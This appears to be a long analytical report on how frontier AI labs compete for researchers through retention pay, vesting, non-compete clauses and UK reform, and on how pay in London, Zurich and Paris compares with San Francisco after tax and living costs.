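OpenAI was already paying people to stay before Meta's campaign. When Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, OpenAI reportedly offered them retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more. Nolan's 2025 article attributes these figures to Reuters. New shares normally vest over several years, so the equity gave people a continuing reason to stay.

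The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI responded to the wider bidding by giving staff more stock than its competitors did and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. A bonus of that size could not have kept someone with a $300 million offer from Meta, but very few people had offers that large. It could easily change the decision of a researcher who earned $1 million a year and had an ordinary offer from another lab.

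OpenAI also made new employees' stock vest sooner. This seems to weaken the incentive to stay, since employees who leave lose their unvested shares. For example, a researcher with a hypothetical grant of 100,000 shares at $40 each, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year, would get nothing by leaving after nine months. If each year's shares vested in equal installments every three months instead, the same researcher would leave with 18,750 shares, worth $750,000.

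Faster vesting is mainly a recruiting tool because it reduces the risk of accepting a job where the work or the manager may turn out to be bad. It could help retention indirectly if people who are free to leave resent their employer less, but it removes a financial penalty for leaving, and OpenAI would need to keep making new grants to replace that penalty.

Letting staff sell shares can help a lab keep them, but it can also make it easier for them to leave. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Such a sale weakens one of Meta's best recruiting arguments, that its pay can be spent while a start-up's shares may never be turned into cash. Staff can get cash without resigning or waiting for a stock-market listing. But someone who has just sold several million dollars of shares can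 also afford to leave and start a company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused to match Meta's offers. He said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. He also said that employees were staying anyway.

Refusing to match rival offers has a commercial justification as well as a moral one. Suppose a lab has 50 equally good researchers who each earn $1 million a year, and a rival offers one of them $25 million. Matching the offer costs an extra $24 million a year. If the other 49 then insist on equal treatment, the extra cost rises to $1.2 billion a year. If the lab refuses them, each has a good reason to seek a rival offer. If the lab instead publicly refuses to match offers for anyone, staff know that getting one won't earn them a raise.

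A lab can more easily refuse to raise individual pay packages when it has something else to offer. Amodei refused, but Anthropic's staff owned shares in a private company that many expected to become much more valuable, so those who turned down Meta could still hope to make more than an ordinary salary. Several DeepMind employees told Nolan in 2026 that unlisted stock at Anthropic and OpenAI was drawing people away. The same policy might be much more expensive for a lab with a falling share price.

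### Making people wait

In Britain, an employer can sometimes use a non-compete clause or garden leave to delay a researcher's move without outbidding other employers. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from working for a competitor, or starting one, for a set time after the job ends. Garden leave applies earlier, during the notice period, when the employer keeps an employee who has resigned on the payroll but gives them no work.

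Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months while continuing to pay their normal salaries. For the researcher, this is much like garden leave. For example, someone on a $400,000 salary with an offer worth $1.45 million a year elsewhere would lose $1.05 million by waiting a year on salary alone. A frontier lab hiring them could make up that loss, but many start-ups could not.

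The delay also makes the recruit less valuable to a rival, because their knowledge of their old lab's experiments goes out of date. If that knowledge lost half its value every six months, only a quarter of its value would remain after a year. A year's salary could be a cheap way for DeepMind to protect results that cost tens of millions of dollars in computing.

A lab in San Francisco can't use a non-compete to keep a researcher from joining a rival, because California does not enforce non-competes. It can sue a former employee who takes trade secrets, but it can't block a move simply because the person knows a lot. The rules differ considerably among the four places most relevant to this competition.

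| Place | Will a court enforce a non-compete? | Does the law require payment for it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | No | No clause to pay for |
| Britain | Only if the employer shows that it is reasonable | No |
| France | Yes, within limits on its length and area | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes, within limits and normally for up to three years | No |

A non-compete is unenforceable in British law unless the employer persuades a court that it is reasonable, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Courts accept more than 12 months only in exceptional cases. But the loser generally pays both sides' legal costs, so an employee may obey a clause that a court would not have enforced. Over 40 per cent of British workers who earn £100,000 or more have a non-compete in their contracts.

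French employers must compensate workers for as long as a non-compete restricts them, so including the clause in every contract is expensive. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, a non-compete binds only employees who had access to customers or business secrets, and only if their use of that knowledge could seriously harm the employer. A senior researcher would often meet that test. The clause lapses if the employer dismisses the person without good reason. It is not publicly known how often labs in Paris or Zurich use such clauses.

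Moving to California may not free a London researcher from a non-compete. Since 2024 California law has treated these clauses as void wherever the parties signed them, but a British court doesn't have to follow that law, and the former employer could still sue in Britain. The uncertainty may be enough to make a researcher or a new employer wait.

### Do non-competes reduce movement?

Michigan had long refused to enforce non-competes, but in 1985 it repealed that rule, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition law. The change gave researchers a good opportunity to study how enforcing non-competes affects whether employees leave. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, comparing Michigan with states that still did not enforce the clauses.

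After the change, inventors in Michigan became less likely to switch employers than inventors in the other states. The effect was larger for people with skills specific to their company and for those in narrow technical fields. The repeal seems to have been unintended, so Michigan's employers probably hadn't asked for it in response to staff leaving. If they had, it would be hard to separate cause from effect. The method misses people who changed jobs and never patented again.

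In a later study, *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that Michigan's enforcement of non-competes drove some inventors to states that didn't enforce them, especially inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more impact. London could lose researchers in a similar way, since they can compare their contracts with those in California. But the effect is probably weaker between countries, because inventors didn't need a visa to move between American states.

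Senior AI researchers resemble the specialists in the Michigan study, and a 2019 study cited by the Department for Business and Trade also found a stronger effect in knowledge-intensive occupations. Non-competes probably reduce pay as well. A 2021 study in the department's review found that stricter enforcement lowered earnings by up to 4 per cent. At the labs, this would happen because a rival's offer is worth less to a researcher who can't accept it for a year, so the current employer doesn't have to pay as much to match it.

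Employers also have arguments for non-compete clauses. Another 2019 study cited by the department found that moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with a 14 per cent increase in training that taught or improved skills. A lab that can delay departures may also be more willing to let staff see results from across the company. The department expects some employers would respond to a ban by sharing less information internally, which could slow research even as changing jobs became easier.

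### Reform in Britain

In May 2023 British ministers announced a three-month limit on non-competes, but no law followed. The Department for Business and Trade reopened the question in November 2025 with options including a complete ban, a time limit, and a ban for people below a certain salary. The Competition and Markets Authority supported a ban below a salary threshold and a time limit above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026).

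In September 2026 Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. Crane (2026) noted that day, in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, that the government had given no details of how it would work. The Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

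Whether senior researchers benefit will depend on how non-compete clauses are restricted. A ban that applied only below a salary threshold would almost certainly not cover them. The department's paper gives Washington State's threshold for employees, about £93,000, as an example, and frontier labs advertise salaries far above that. A three-month limit would shorten DeepMind's reported restrictions by at least half. Another option would set the limit at three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six months for smaller ones, so a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff could restrict a researcher for twice as long as DeepMind could.

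Even a complete ban on non-competes might not be enough, because employers could lengthen notice periods and put people on garden leave instead. City lawyers are already prepared for this, according to *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (Ward-Brennan, 2026). Burnham said the government would also act on lengthy notice periods. If it does not, a lab that already pays its researchers to wait before joining a competitor could get almost the same result by redrafting their contracts.

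### What labs offer besides money

Access to computing power can matter as much to researchers as pay, because they need it to test their ideas. It can also be worth more than their pay. By Epoch AI's estimate, a researcher who decided how to use 1 per cent of Anthropic's training compute in 2025 would have controlled about $41 million worth. Nolan wrote in 2026 that Google's computing power is still one of DeepMind's attractions. But a lab may have to take the computing power it promises a new recruit from someone already there, who may then become easier for a rival to hire.

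Freedom to publish used to be one of DeepMind's strengths. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Zeki Data found that DeepMind's position in the talent market worsened over the same period and suggested the new rules may have contributed.

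The timing alone is weak evidence that publication rules drove researchers to leave, since rivals were also offering large packages. The rules also don't explain well why many of those who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep important details of how they train their models secret too. They could better explain why some researchers left to found their own companies, where they set the rules.

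A former DeepMind engineer also complained to Nolan about the choice of work, saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and were "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, praised its openness to debate and the autonomy it gives researchers, according to a 2025 report by the investment firm SignalFire. Autonomy may be easier to offer in a young company than in one with Google's range of products, and Anthropic could find it harder to maintain as it grows.

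Some researchers want a say in what their employer does with the technology. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon. Turner lobbied senior colleagues, had lunch with Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, and wrote directly to the chief executive. Google signed the agreement, and Turner resigned over an objection that a retention bonus would not have addressed.

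## How does pay in London, Zurich and Paris compare with US pay?

Anthropic's job advertisements give the clearest comparison of European and American salaries, because they state pay bands for similar research engineering jobs in San Francisco, London and Zurich. In 2026 the company's base salaries in the two European cities were within about 4 per cent of those in San Francisco at market exchange rates. Its London salaries were already level with its American ones in 2025, and both then rose steeply. There is much less evidence for other labs, especially in Paris.

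### One pay band in three currencies

In San Francisco, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Discovery* (2026) had a pay band of $350,000 to $850,000 in March, as did its *Research Engineer, RL Infrastructure and Reliability (Knowledge Work)* in June. In London, the band for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) was £260,000 to £630,000 in April. In Zurich, Anthropic was offering CHF 280,000 to CHF 680,000 for a pre-training post in April, and still was in July.

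The table converts these bands at $1.34 to the pound and 0.83 Swiss francs to the dollar. The franc rate is implied by the conversions of some American salaries in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper Blick.

| City | Band in 2026 | Band in dollars | Compared with San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $350,000–$850,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | – |
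| London | £260,000–£630,000 | $348,000–$844,000 | Less than 1% lower |
| Zurich | CHF 280,000–680,000 | $337,000–$819,000 | About 4% lower |

The small Zurich gap may come only from the exchange rate. Benn was writing in November, when the dollar may have bought more francs than it did when Anthropic set the band. At 0.80 francs to the dollar, the band of CHF 280,000 to CHF 680,000 is exactly $350,000 to $850,000. The London band matches the American one at about $1.35 to the pound. In all three cities the top of the band is about 2.4 times the bottom.

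Three separate local pay reviews would be unlikely to produce such a close match. Anthropic probably set one pay band in dollars, converted it and rounded the result. Competition could still be the reason it adopted a common pay scale. Benn says the contest among American companies for AI specialists reached Switzerland long ago, and names Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as Anthropic's rivals.

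A London employee paid in pounds still bears the exchange-rate risk. If the pound fell to $1.20, the top of the London band would be worth $756,000, 11 per cent less than the top of the San Francisco band, until Anthropic revised the London band.

### London was level before 2026

The best way to test whether the pay gap between London and San Francisco has closed is to compare pay for the same job in both cities, such as Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*. The engineer keeps the company's largest training runs working, including on some evenings and weekends before a new model comes out. The team has members in both cities, so they could easily notice if the company paid them differently for the same work.

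In January 2026 the London band was £250,000 to £435,000. An older San Francisco advertisement for Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* job, which has no exact date, gives a band of $315,000 to $560,000. Anthropic was using the same band for another San Francisco post in January. By June, it was offering £260,000 to £630,000 for the *Pretraining Scaling* job in London and $350,000 to $850,000 in San Francisco.

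The comparison for 2025 is less exact because the jobs differ. In July, Anthropic advertised a London post, *Research Engineer, Search*, at £250,000 to £270,000, and in September it advertised an American pre-training post at $315,000 to $340,000. In January 2026, however, it advertised the same kind of alignment research post in London and San Francisco with exactly these two pay bands.

The next table uses $1.34 to the pound throughout, so any change in it comes from Anthropic's decisions and not from the currency market.

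| Date and job | London | London in dollars | United States | London compared with US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2025, two different jobs | £250,000–£270,000 | $335,000–$362,000 | $315,000–$340,000 | 6% higher |
| January 2026, Pretraining Scaling | £250,000–£435,000 | $335,000–$583,000 | $315,000–$560,000 | 4–6% higher |
| June 2026, Pretraining Scaling | £260,000–£630,000 | $348,000–$844,000 | $350,000–$850,000 | Less than 1% lower |

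London salaries started this period slightly ahead of American ones and ended level with them. The top of the Pretraining Scaling band rose by 45 per cent in London and 52 per cent in San Francisco, while the bottom rose by only 4 per cent and 11 per cent respectively.

London's early lead over US pay may have been unintended. The older London and US salary bands are equal at an exchange rate of $1.26 to $1.29 to the pound, and the newer ones at about $1.35. Anthropic may have been aiming for equal pay all along, but converted the older US band at an outdated rate and used a more recent one when it raised salaries.

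Anthropic's salaries were rising together in London and Silicon Valley, which doesn't fit City AM's description of London pay as "rapidly converging" with Silicon Valley's. Sifted's *Anthropic offers £340k to top AI talent in European hiring spree* (2025) was wrong about Anthropic's base salaries at the time when it described European researchers as available for "a fraction of the cost" of those in Silicon Valley. The description may have been true of start-ups, or of equity, which the advertisements don't quantify.

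An earlier gap could have closed before July 2025. Anthropic registered its British company in January 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)*, so it had two and a half years to change its policy. In January 2026, the Zurich advertisement for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* included no salary. The first Zurich figures date from that spring, when the company was already using the higher band, so we can't tell from them whether Zurich pay had caught up.

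### Misleading comparisons

Two Anthropic jobs with similar titles can have very different pay bands in the same city. In London in January 2026, the maximum was £435,000 for Pretraining Scaling and £270,000 for *Research Engineer, Multimodal*. In the United States that month, Anthropic offered up to $425,000 for one pre-training job, $135,000 less than the maximum for Pretraining Scaling.

Comparing different jobs can therefore suggest a pay gap between cities where none exists. In March 2026 Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026) listed a London pay range of £260,000 to £370,000. The top of that range is worth about $496,000, 42 per cent less than the $850,000 maximum for the Discovery post in San Francisco that month. The jobs are different, so the comparison doesn't show what Anthropic would pay the same person in each city.

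Comparing different jobs also exaggerates pay growth. The maximum London salary was £270,000 in the Search advertisement of July 2025 and £630,000 in the Pretraining Scaling advertisement of June 2026, which looks like a rise of 133 per cent in under a year. The maximum for Pretraining Scaling rose by 45 per cent between January and June, a remarkable rise but only about a third as large.

Even identical bands don't guarantee equal salaries, because the 2026 bands are so wide. Suppose Anthropic typically placed new London staff a quarter of the way up the band and new San Francisco staff halfway up. A Londoner would get £352,500, or about $472,000, which is 21 per cent less than the $600,000 a San Francisco colleague would get. Nobody could detect this gap from the advertisements, and only figures for the salaries people accepted could rule it out.

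Some of the most sought-after people earn more than the top of any advertised pay band. Anthropic's applications for H-1B visas, which let American employers hire skilled foreigners, list base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million for two members of technical staff, according to a summary of a Business Insider analysis by dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. The higher salary is 62 per cent above the advertised maximum of $850,000. American visa records don't cover salaries in Europe, so a transatlantic gap could remain among the very best-paid researchers even if everyone else's salaries are equal.

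### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI's American figures also come from visa applications. Its base salaries for AI researchers ranged from $245,000 to $685,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and engineers could earn around $500,000, according to dev.ua. The company hired more than 60 foreign employees that quarter, who may not be typical of its American staff because they needed visas.

In May 2026 OpenAI was advertising several software engineering and infrastructure posts in London at nearly £450,000 plus equity, City AM reported. That is about $603,000, a fifth more than the $500,000 that engineers could earn according to the visa filings. This makes it unlikely that base salaries are much lower in London than in the US. It doesn't show that OpenAI pays more in London, because the London figures are several months newer, and Anthropic's top US salary for one job rose by half in about that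 time.

City AM gave no salaries for Google DeepMind's London vacancies. Fortune's pay range for research scientists at Meta can't be compared across countries because there are no London or Zurich figures for the same grades. It is also unclear how Microsoft's pay differs between countries. Most of the evidence for equal salaries therefore comes from Anthropic, one of the youngest and fastest-growing labs. The same policy would be more expensive for older companies with thousands of staff in Europe, because they would have to raise many existing salaries.

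### Paris, and who has to publish pay

Comparing one employer's pay for the same research job works for London and Zurich but is of little use for Paris, because Anthropic's office there is mainly commercial. Mistral does research in Paris but has no equivalent San Francisco pay scale. Its advertisement for an AI scientist in Zurich, which appeared on the same job board as Anthropic's in April 2026, gave no salary.

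The closest guide to pay in Paris is a range for Europe as a whole. Founders, recruiters and investors told Sifted in August 2025 that start-ups on the continent and in Britain might pay £90,000 to £200,000 ($121,000 to $268,000) for jobs like those at Anthropic, with the best-funded ones nearer the top. Even the top of that range would be below the bottom of Anthropic's American band at the time. Mistral has far more money than most start-ups and may pay more.

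If Anthropic extended its 2026 San Francisco pay band to Paris, salaries there would range from about €299,000 to €726,000, assuming a rate of $1.17 to the euro. If an American lab paid its Paris researchers well below that, it would suggest that the lab offers equal pay only in the cities where it most wants to hire.

American salaries are easier to find partly because of differences in the law. California requires employers with 15 or more staff to state a pay range in job advertisements. Anthropic published its London pay bands in 2025, although British law did not require it to. Employers that disclose pay voluntarily can also stop doing so. Benn reported that Anthropic was again looking for AI engineers and researchers in Zurich in November 2026, but this time did not advertise the pay.

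The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive could eventually provide pay figures for Paris. It requires employers to tell candidates the starting salary or its range early enough for them to negotiate, and it gave member states until 7 June 2026 to write this into national law. However, employers don't have to include the range in the job advertisement, so a Paris lab could comply by emailing it to each candidate before the interview, without making it public.

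Existing employees may gain more from the directive, since they can ask what their employer pays on average, by sex, for the same work or work of equal value. It also bars employers from asking applicants about their previous pay. That could be awkward for a lab that wants to compensate a recruit for unvested shares, but the recruit can volunteer the information and has good reason to. Britain and Switzerland do not have to follow the directive because they are outside the EU.

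### What British company accounts add

Labs' accounts for their British subsidiaries record staff costs, including the equity that job advertisements leave out. City AM's *Anthropic*, an article on the company's 2024 accounts, reports that its British staff grew from six to 43 in a year and that total staff costs were £24 million. It also puts OpenAI's British headcount for 2024 at 55. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) gives OpenAI's staff costs for 2024 and 2025.

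| | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 43 | 55 | 110 |
| Total staff costs | £24m | £60.7m | £258m |
| Cost per employee | £558,000 | £1.1m | £2.3m |
| Wages and salaries per employee | £286,000 | – | £794,000 |
| Share awards per employee | £223,000 | – | £1.53m |

Anthropic's wage figure is close to the salaries it advertised in London in 2025, but OpenAI's average of £794,000 is far more than the roughly £450,000 it advertised for London engineers in May 2026. The accounts record a wage bill of £87.3 million for OpenAI's 110 employees. If all of them had received $685,000, the highest base salary for researchers in OpenAI's American visa filings, the bill would have been about £56 million.

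Cash bonuses probably make up much of the difference. OpenAI was paying large retention bonuses in 2025, and company accounts normally count bonuses as wages. The wages figure may also include some employer taxes. Anthropic's social security costs were £1.6 million in 2024, or 13 per cent of wages. The same proportion at OpenAI would be about £11 million, but its total staff costs leave less than £3 million for pensions, social security and everything else after wages and share awards. So £794,000 is a poor estimate of an ordinary London salary at OpenAI.

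The accounts are more useful for comparing equity. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee across the whole company (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). The British average of £1.53 million is about $2.05 million, over a third more. If OpenAI gave its London staff half as many shares as people doing the same jobs in San Francisco, London would need a much larger proportion of highly paid staff or recent recruits to reach that average.

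Half of OpenAI's British staff had joined within about a year, so recent recruits matter to the London average. That average is high, which makes a large equity discount less likely, but it can't show that grants are equal. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish the number of shares it grants for the same job in each city.

### Why £2.3 million is not typical pay

The cost of a share award depends on the company's value when it makes the grant. A lab might grant each new recruit 40,000 shares that vest over four years. At $40 a share, each grant costs $1.6 million. If the price doubles before the next recruit arrives, the same number of shares costs $3.2 million. Average pay in the accounts rises, even though the lab hasn't changed its policy.

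Accountants generally don't adjust the recorded cost of an ordinary share award when the share price later moves, so the accounts can understate what longer-serving staff have gained. An employee who received shares at $40 that are now worth $80 has twice what the company recorded. If the price fell to $20, they would have half the recorded amount.

The timing of the charge adds to the cost of a growing office. International accounting rules treat each instalment of a grant as a separate award and spread its cost over the time until it vests. With a $4 million grant that vests in four equal yearly instalments, the first year includes all of the first instalment, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth:

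first-year charge = $1 million × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = about $2.08 million

The employee receives only $1 million of shares that year, valued at the original price. If OpenAI's British arm follows these rules, hiring so many people in 2025 would have raised its average cost well above the value of the shares they received.

Rising valuations will make later accounts even harder to compare. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in its October 2025 share sale, and a year later it was reportedly seeking money at about $1.4 trillion, according to Ingham. Anthropic's value rose from $183 billion in 2025 to a possible $2 trillion when it filed for its stock-market listing, according to *Anthropic reveals $80bn loss as AI giant files for blockbuster IPO* (Koopman, 2026). That would be an elevenfold increase, so its British share costs of £223,000 per employee in 2024 are out of date. The 2025 accounts,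 normally due at the end of September 2026, would be a better guide to its equity grants but would also be out of date.

The average also includes people who do no research. OpenAI's British company sells the group's products as well as developing them, and it put its research and development costs at £117.8 million in 2025. Even if all of that went on staff, £140 million of the £258 million must have gone to people in other work, unless the company left some researchers' share awards out of the research figure. Sales jobs can pay much less. City AM reported that some at Anthropic's London office offered close to £200,000 a year.

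A few very large pay packages could also raise the average. Suppose ten of OpenAI's 110 British employees cost £12 million each. The other 100 would then cost £138 million in total, or an average of £1.38 million each, about 40 per cent less than the overall average of £2.3 million.

### Compared with local pay

Anthropic's salaries in Zurich are far above what most engineers there could earn elsewhere. An AI engineer in Switzerland earns CHF 113,600 on average, according to the job site Swissdevjobs, which Benn cites. Benn points out that the top of Anthropic's band is almost six times as much. The bottom of the band, CHF 280,000, is a better guide for someone who has just qualified for the job, and is about 2.5 times the average.

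But the Swiss average includes many engineers who build applications with other companies' models and have never trained a large model themselves. A senior researcher at Google DeepMind in Zurich probably already earns much more than CHF 113,600, so Anthropic's offer would be a smaller raise. Few people have accepted such an offer yet. Anthropic planned to create 150 jobs in Zurich but had only about 20 employees there in November 2026.

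The difference was also large in London. In August 2025 all eight of Anthropic's vacancies for AI engineers there offered at least £225,000, according to Sifted, while the best-funded European start-ups were paying about £200,000 for senior people. A research engineer on Anthropic's reinforcement learning team, which trains models by rewarding good answers, could earn up to £340,000. Some start-ups have since raised their pay, including Jack & Jill, which set a minimum of £360,000, but the top of Anthropic's London band has risen too.

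Moving from a London start-up to a frontier lab's London office may therefore bring a much larger raise than moving from that office to San Francisco. Someone on £200,000 would gain at least £60,000 a year by joining Anthropic within its 2026 London band, and could in principle triple their salary. An Anthropic researcher who moved from the top of the London band to the top of the San Francisco band would gain less than 1 per cent, before accounting for tax and the cost of living.

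## Is a European offer worth as much after tax, housing and visas?

A researcher who earns $1 million a year in San Francisco, half in salary and half in vested shares, keeps about $531,000 after tax. The same package would leave about $546,000 in London, $600,000 in Zurich and $472,000 in Paris. For a single person, a matching offer is worth at least as much after tax in London, but clearly less in Paris unless they qualify for a tax break for new arrivals.

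### One package in four tax systems

These figures are for a single researcher with no children and no other income, who lives in the same city all year and claims only standard deductions. The shares come from an ordinary American plan, so all four countries treat the $500,000 as pay when the shares vest. The figures exclude workplace pension saving. The exchange rates are $1.34 to the pound, 0.83 francs to the dollar and $1.17 to the euro. A $500,000 salary is within Anthropic's advertised bands in San Francisco, London and Zurich, but the Paris offer is hypothetical.

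Federal income tax is the largest item in San Francisco, at $320,000. This figure uses the standard deduction of $16,100 and the top rate of 37 per cent above $640,600 (IRS, 2025). California income tax adds $102,000, based on the brackets in ustax.tools' *California Income Tax Brackets for 2026*, an unofficial guide.

The researcher also pays $13,000 for state disability insurance, which takes 1.3 per cent of all wages, according to California EDD's *Contribution Rates, Withholding Schedules, and Meals and Lodging Values*. Social Security, the federal pension scheme, costs an employee at most $11,439, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025). Medicare, the health scheme for older people, has no ceiling and costs the researcher $21,700.

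The London package is worth about £746,000. Britain charges 45 per cent tax on income above £125,140 and gives people who earn that much no tax-free allowance. National Insurance, a social security contribution, falls to 2 per cent on earnings above £50,270.

Zurich residents pay federal, cantonal and city income tax. At this income the federal tax is about 11.5 per cent. The canton and city each charge a multiple of a basic tax with a top rate of 13 per cent, and the calculation assumes the two multiples add up to 2.15. The main social contribution is 5.3 per cent of all pay.

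The top rate of French income tax is also 45 per cent, but a surcharge on high incomes adds as much as 4 percentage points, and social contributions are much higher. The Paris figure uses the income tax scale that France applied in 2026 to 2025 income.

| | San Francisco | London | Zurich | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income taxes | $422,000 | $432,000 | $345,000 | $382,000 |
| Employee's social contributions | $46,000 | $23,000 | $55,000 | $146,000 |
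| Take-home pay | $531,000 | $546,000 | $600,000 | $472,000 |

(Rounding means that some columns don't add up to exactly $1 million.)

One clause in the share plan could reverse London's lead of about $15,000 in take-home pay. British employers pay 15 per cent National Insurance on share awards and can ask employees to cover it. On $500,000 of shares, that would cost the employee $75,000, or about $41,000 after income tax relief. Take-home pay in London would then be about $505,000 a year, 5 per cent less than in San Francisco.

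Marriage can also reverse the order of London and San Francisco, because American couples can file a joint tax return while Britain taxes each person separately. If the researcher's spouse has no income, take-home pay rises to about $587,000 in San Francisco and $511,000 in Paris but stays at $546,000 in London, 7 per cent less than in San Francisco. Zurich stays ahead, since Swiss couples at this income also pay less tax than a single person.

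### When the shares go on rising

Suppose the researcher keeps the $500,000 of shares for more than a year after vesting, then sells them at double their value in another year with $1 million of pay. The federal government taxes the gain at its lower long-term rate, which Doeren Mayhew's *IRS Releases 2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustments, Includes Amendments From OBBBA* lists separately from the rates on pay. A further tax on investment income brings the federal total to 23.8 per cent. California has no lower rate for long-term gains, so it takes up to another 13.3 per cent of the gain.

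| City | Tax on the $500,000 gain |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $185,000 |
| London | $119,000 |
| Zurich | None |
| Paris | $177,000 |

Switzerland does not tax private capital gains, and for someone whose employer's shares are rising fast, that can be worth more than all the other tax differences. The exemption covers only the rise after vesting. It may not apply to people who trade so heavily that they count as professional dealers, or to some shares in unlisted companies that employees sell within five years. Zurich also has a yearly wealth tax, which would be a little over CHF 20,000 on shares worth CHF 5 million.

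An American in Zurich gets much less from the exemption, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. US tax credits for Swiss income tax cancel most or all of the federal bill on the original package. But Switzerland does not tax the gain, so the researcher would have no credit to set against it and would owe the IRS about $119,000.

California may still tax part of a share grant that vests after the employee has moved away, according to ustax.tools. If someone works in San Francisco for the first half of a vesting period and in London for the second, the state could treat about half of the shares' value as California income.

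### Tax breaks for new arrivals

Britain exempts most foreign income and gains for the first four tax years after someone arrives, provided they have lived abroad for the previous ten. Shares in an American company normally count as a foreign asset, so a new arrival in London could sell them without paying the $119,000. Someone who has worked at DeepMind in London for years would get no exemption.

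New arrivals in Britain can also claim income tax relief on pay for days they work abroad, up to the lower of 30 per cent of their pay and £300,000 a year. A researcher who spent a fifth of their working days abroad would save about $90,000, although the country where they worked might tax that pay instead.

France's scheme is open to people recruited from abroad who were not tax residents there in any of the previous five calendar years. It can exempt 30 per cent of their pay from income tax, though not from social contributions, until the end of the eighth year after they arrive. The taxable part must be at least what someone in a similar French job would earn. If the exemption applied only to salary, take-home pay in Paris would rise from $472,000 to about $529,000, almost the same as in San Francisco. If it also applied to the shares, which depends on how the share plan is set up, take-home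 pay would be about $591,000.

The French scheme doesn't depend on nationality, so a French researcher returning after six years in California can use it. A colleague who stayed in Paris doesn't qualify and would take home at least $57,000 a year less from the same package. To give both the same take-home pay, a lab would have to offer the one who stayed a much larger package.

France also has a regime for free shares, which halves the taxable value of the first €300,000 a year and delays the tax until the employee sells the shares. Other levies cancel much of the benefit, and in this example the regime would save a few tens of thousands of euros at most.

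### What the employer pays on top

On top of a $1 million package, the employer pays social contributions of about $26,000 in San Francisco, $55,000 in Zurich, $149,000 in London and roughly $350,000 in Paris. The Zurich figure leaves out family allowances and the workplace pension.

If a lab had to keep the total cost of a researcher at its San Francisco level, it could offer about $890,000 in London and $760,000 in Paris. The Paris offer would look a quarter lower than the San Francisco one, even though the lab was spending the same amount. The difference in employment costs might not matter to a lab that believed a researcher was worth $20 million a year, but it matters more when a lab is deciding where to put a team of 50 on ordinary research pay.

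### Rent and prices

Official statistics don't compare these four cities directly. The OECD compares prices between countries, and the American government compares regions within the United States. The next table therefore uses round assumptions, not measured prices. It assumes the researcher spends $160,000 a year in San Francisco, including $60,000 on rent. Rent is 10 per cent lower in London and Zurich than in San Francisco, and 30 per cent lower in Paris. Everything else costs 5 per cent less in London, 25 per cent more in Zurich and 15 per cent less in Paris.

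| | Take-home pay | Rent | Other spending | Left to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | $531,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $371,000 |
| London | $546,000 | $54,000 | $95,000 | $397,000 |
| Zurich | $600,000 | $54,000 | $125,000 | $421,000 |
| Paris | $472,000 | $42,000 | $85,000 | $345,000 |
| Paris, new arrival (salary exemption only) | $529,000 | $42,000 | $85,000 | $402,000 |

The assumptions could be quite wrong without changing the ranking of the cities, because someone on this income saves most of it, and local prices don't affect the return on savings invested in the world stock market. Prices other than rent would have to be 75 per cent higher in Zurich than in San Francisco to cancel Zurich's advantage. Under the ordinary French rules, they would have to be about 40 per cent lower in Paris than in San Francisco to close the gap.

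Prices matter much more to people who spend nearly everything they earn. If the researcher spent the whole package, Zurich would be only about 1 per cent better than San Francisco, and even Paris under the ordinary rules would be about 12 per cent better. A family that needed a large home, childcare and private schools could come close to spending it all. These costs also differ between the cities, and can easily exceed the tax differences between San Francisco and London.

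For a single researcher with this package, real pay in London converges with San Francisco's, and in Zurich it is higher. Paris falls short for residents but not for new arrivals who qualify for the tax break. London's result is the least secure, since it fails if the researcher has a spouse with no income. It also depends on London staff receiving the same number of shares. If they received half as many, take-home pay there would fall by about $133,000.

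### Getting into the United States

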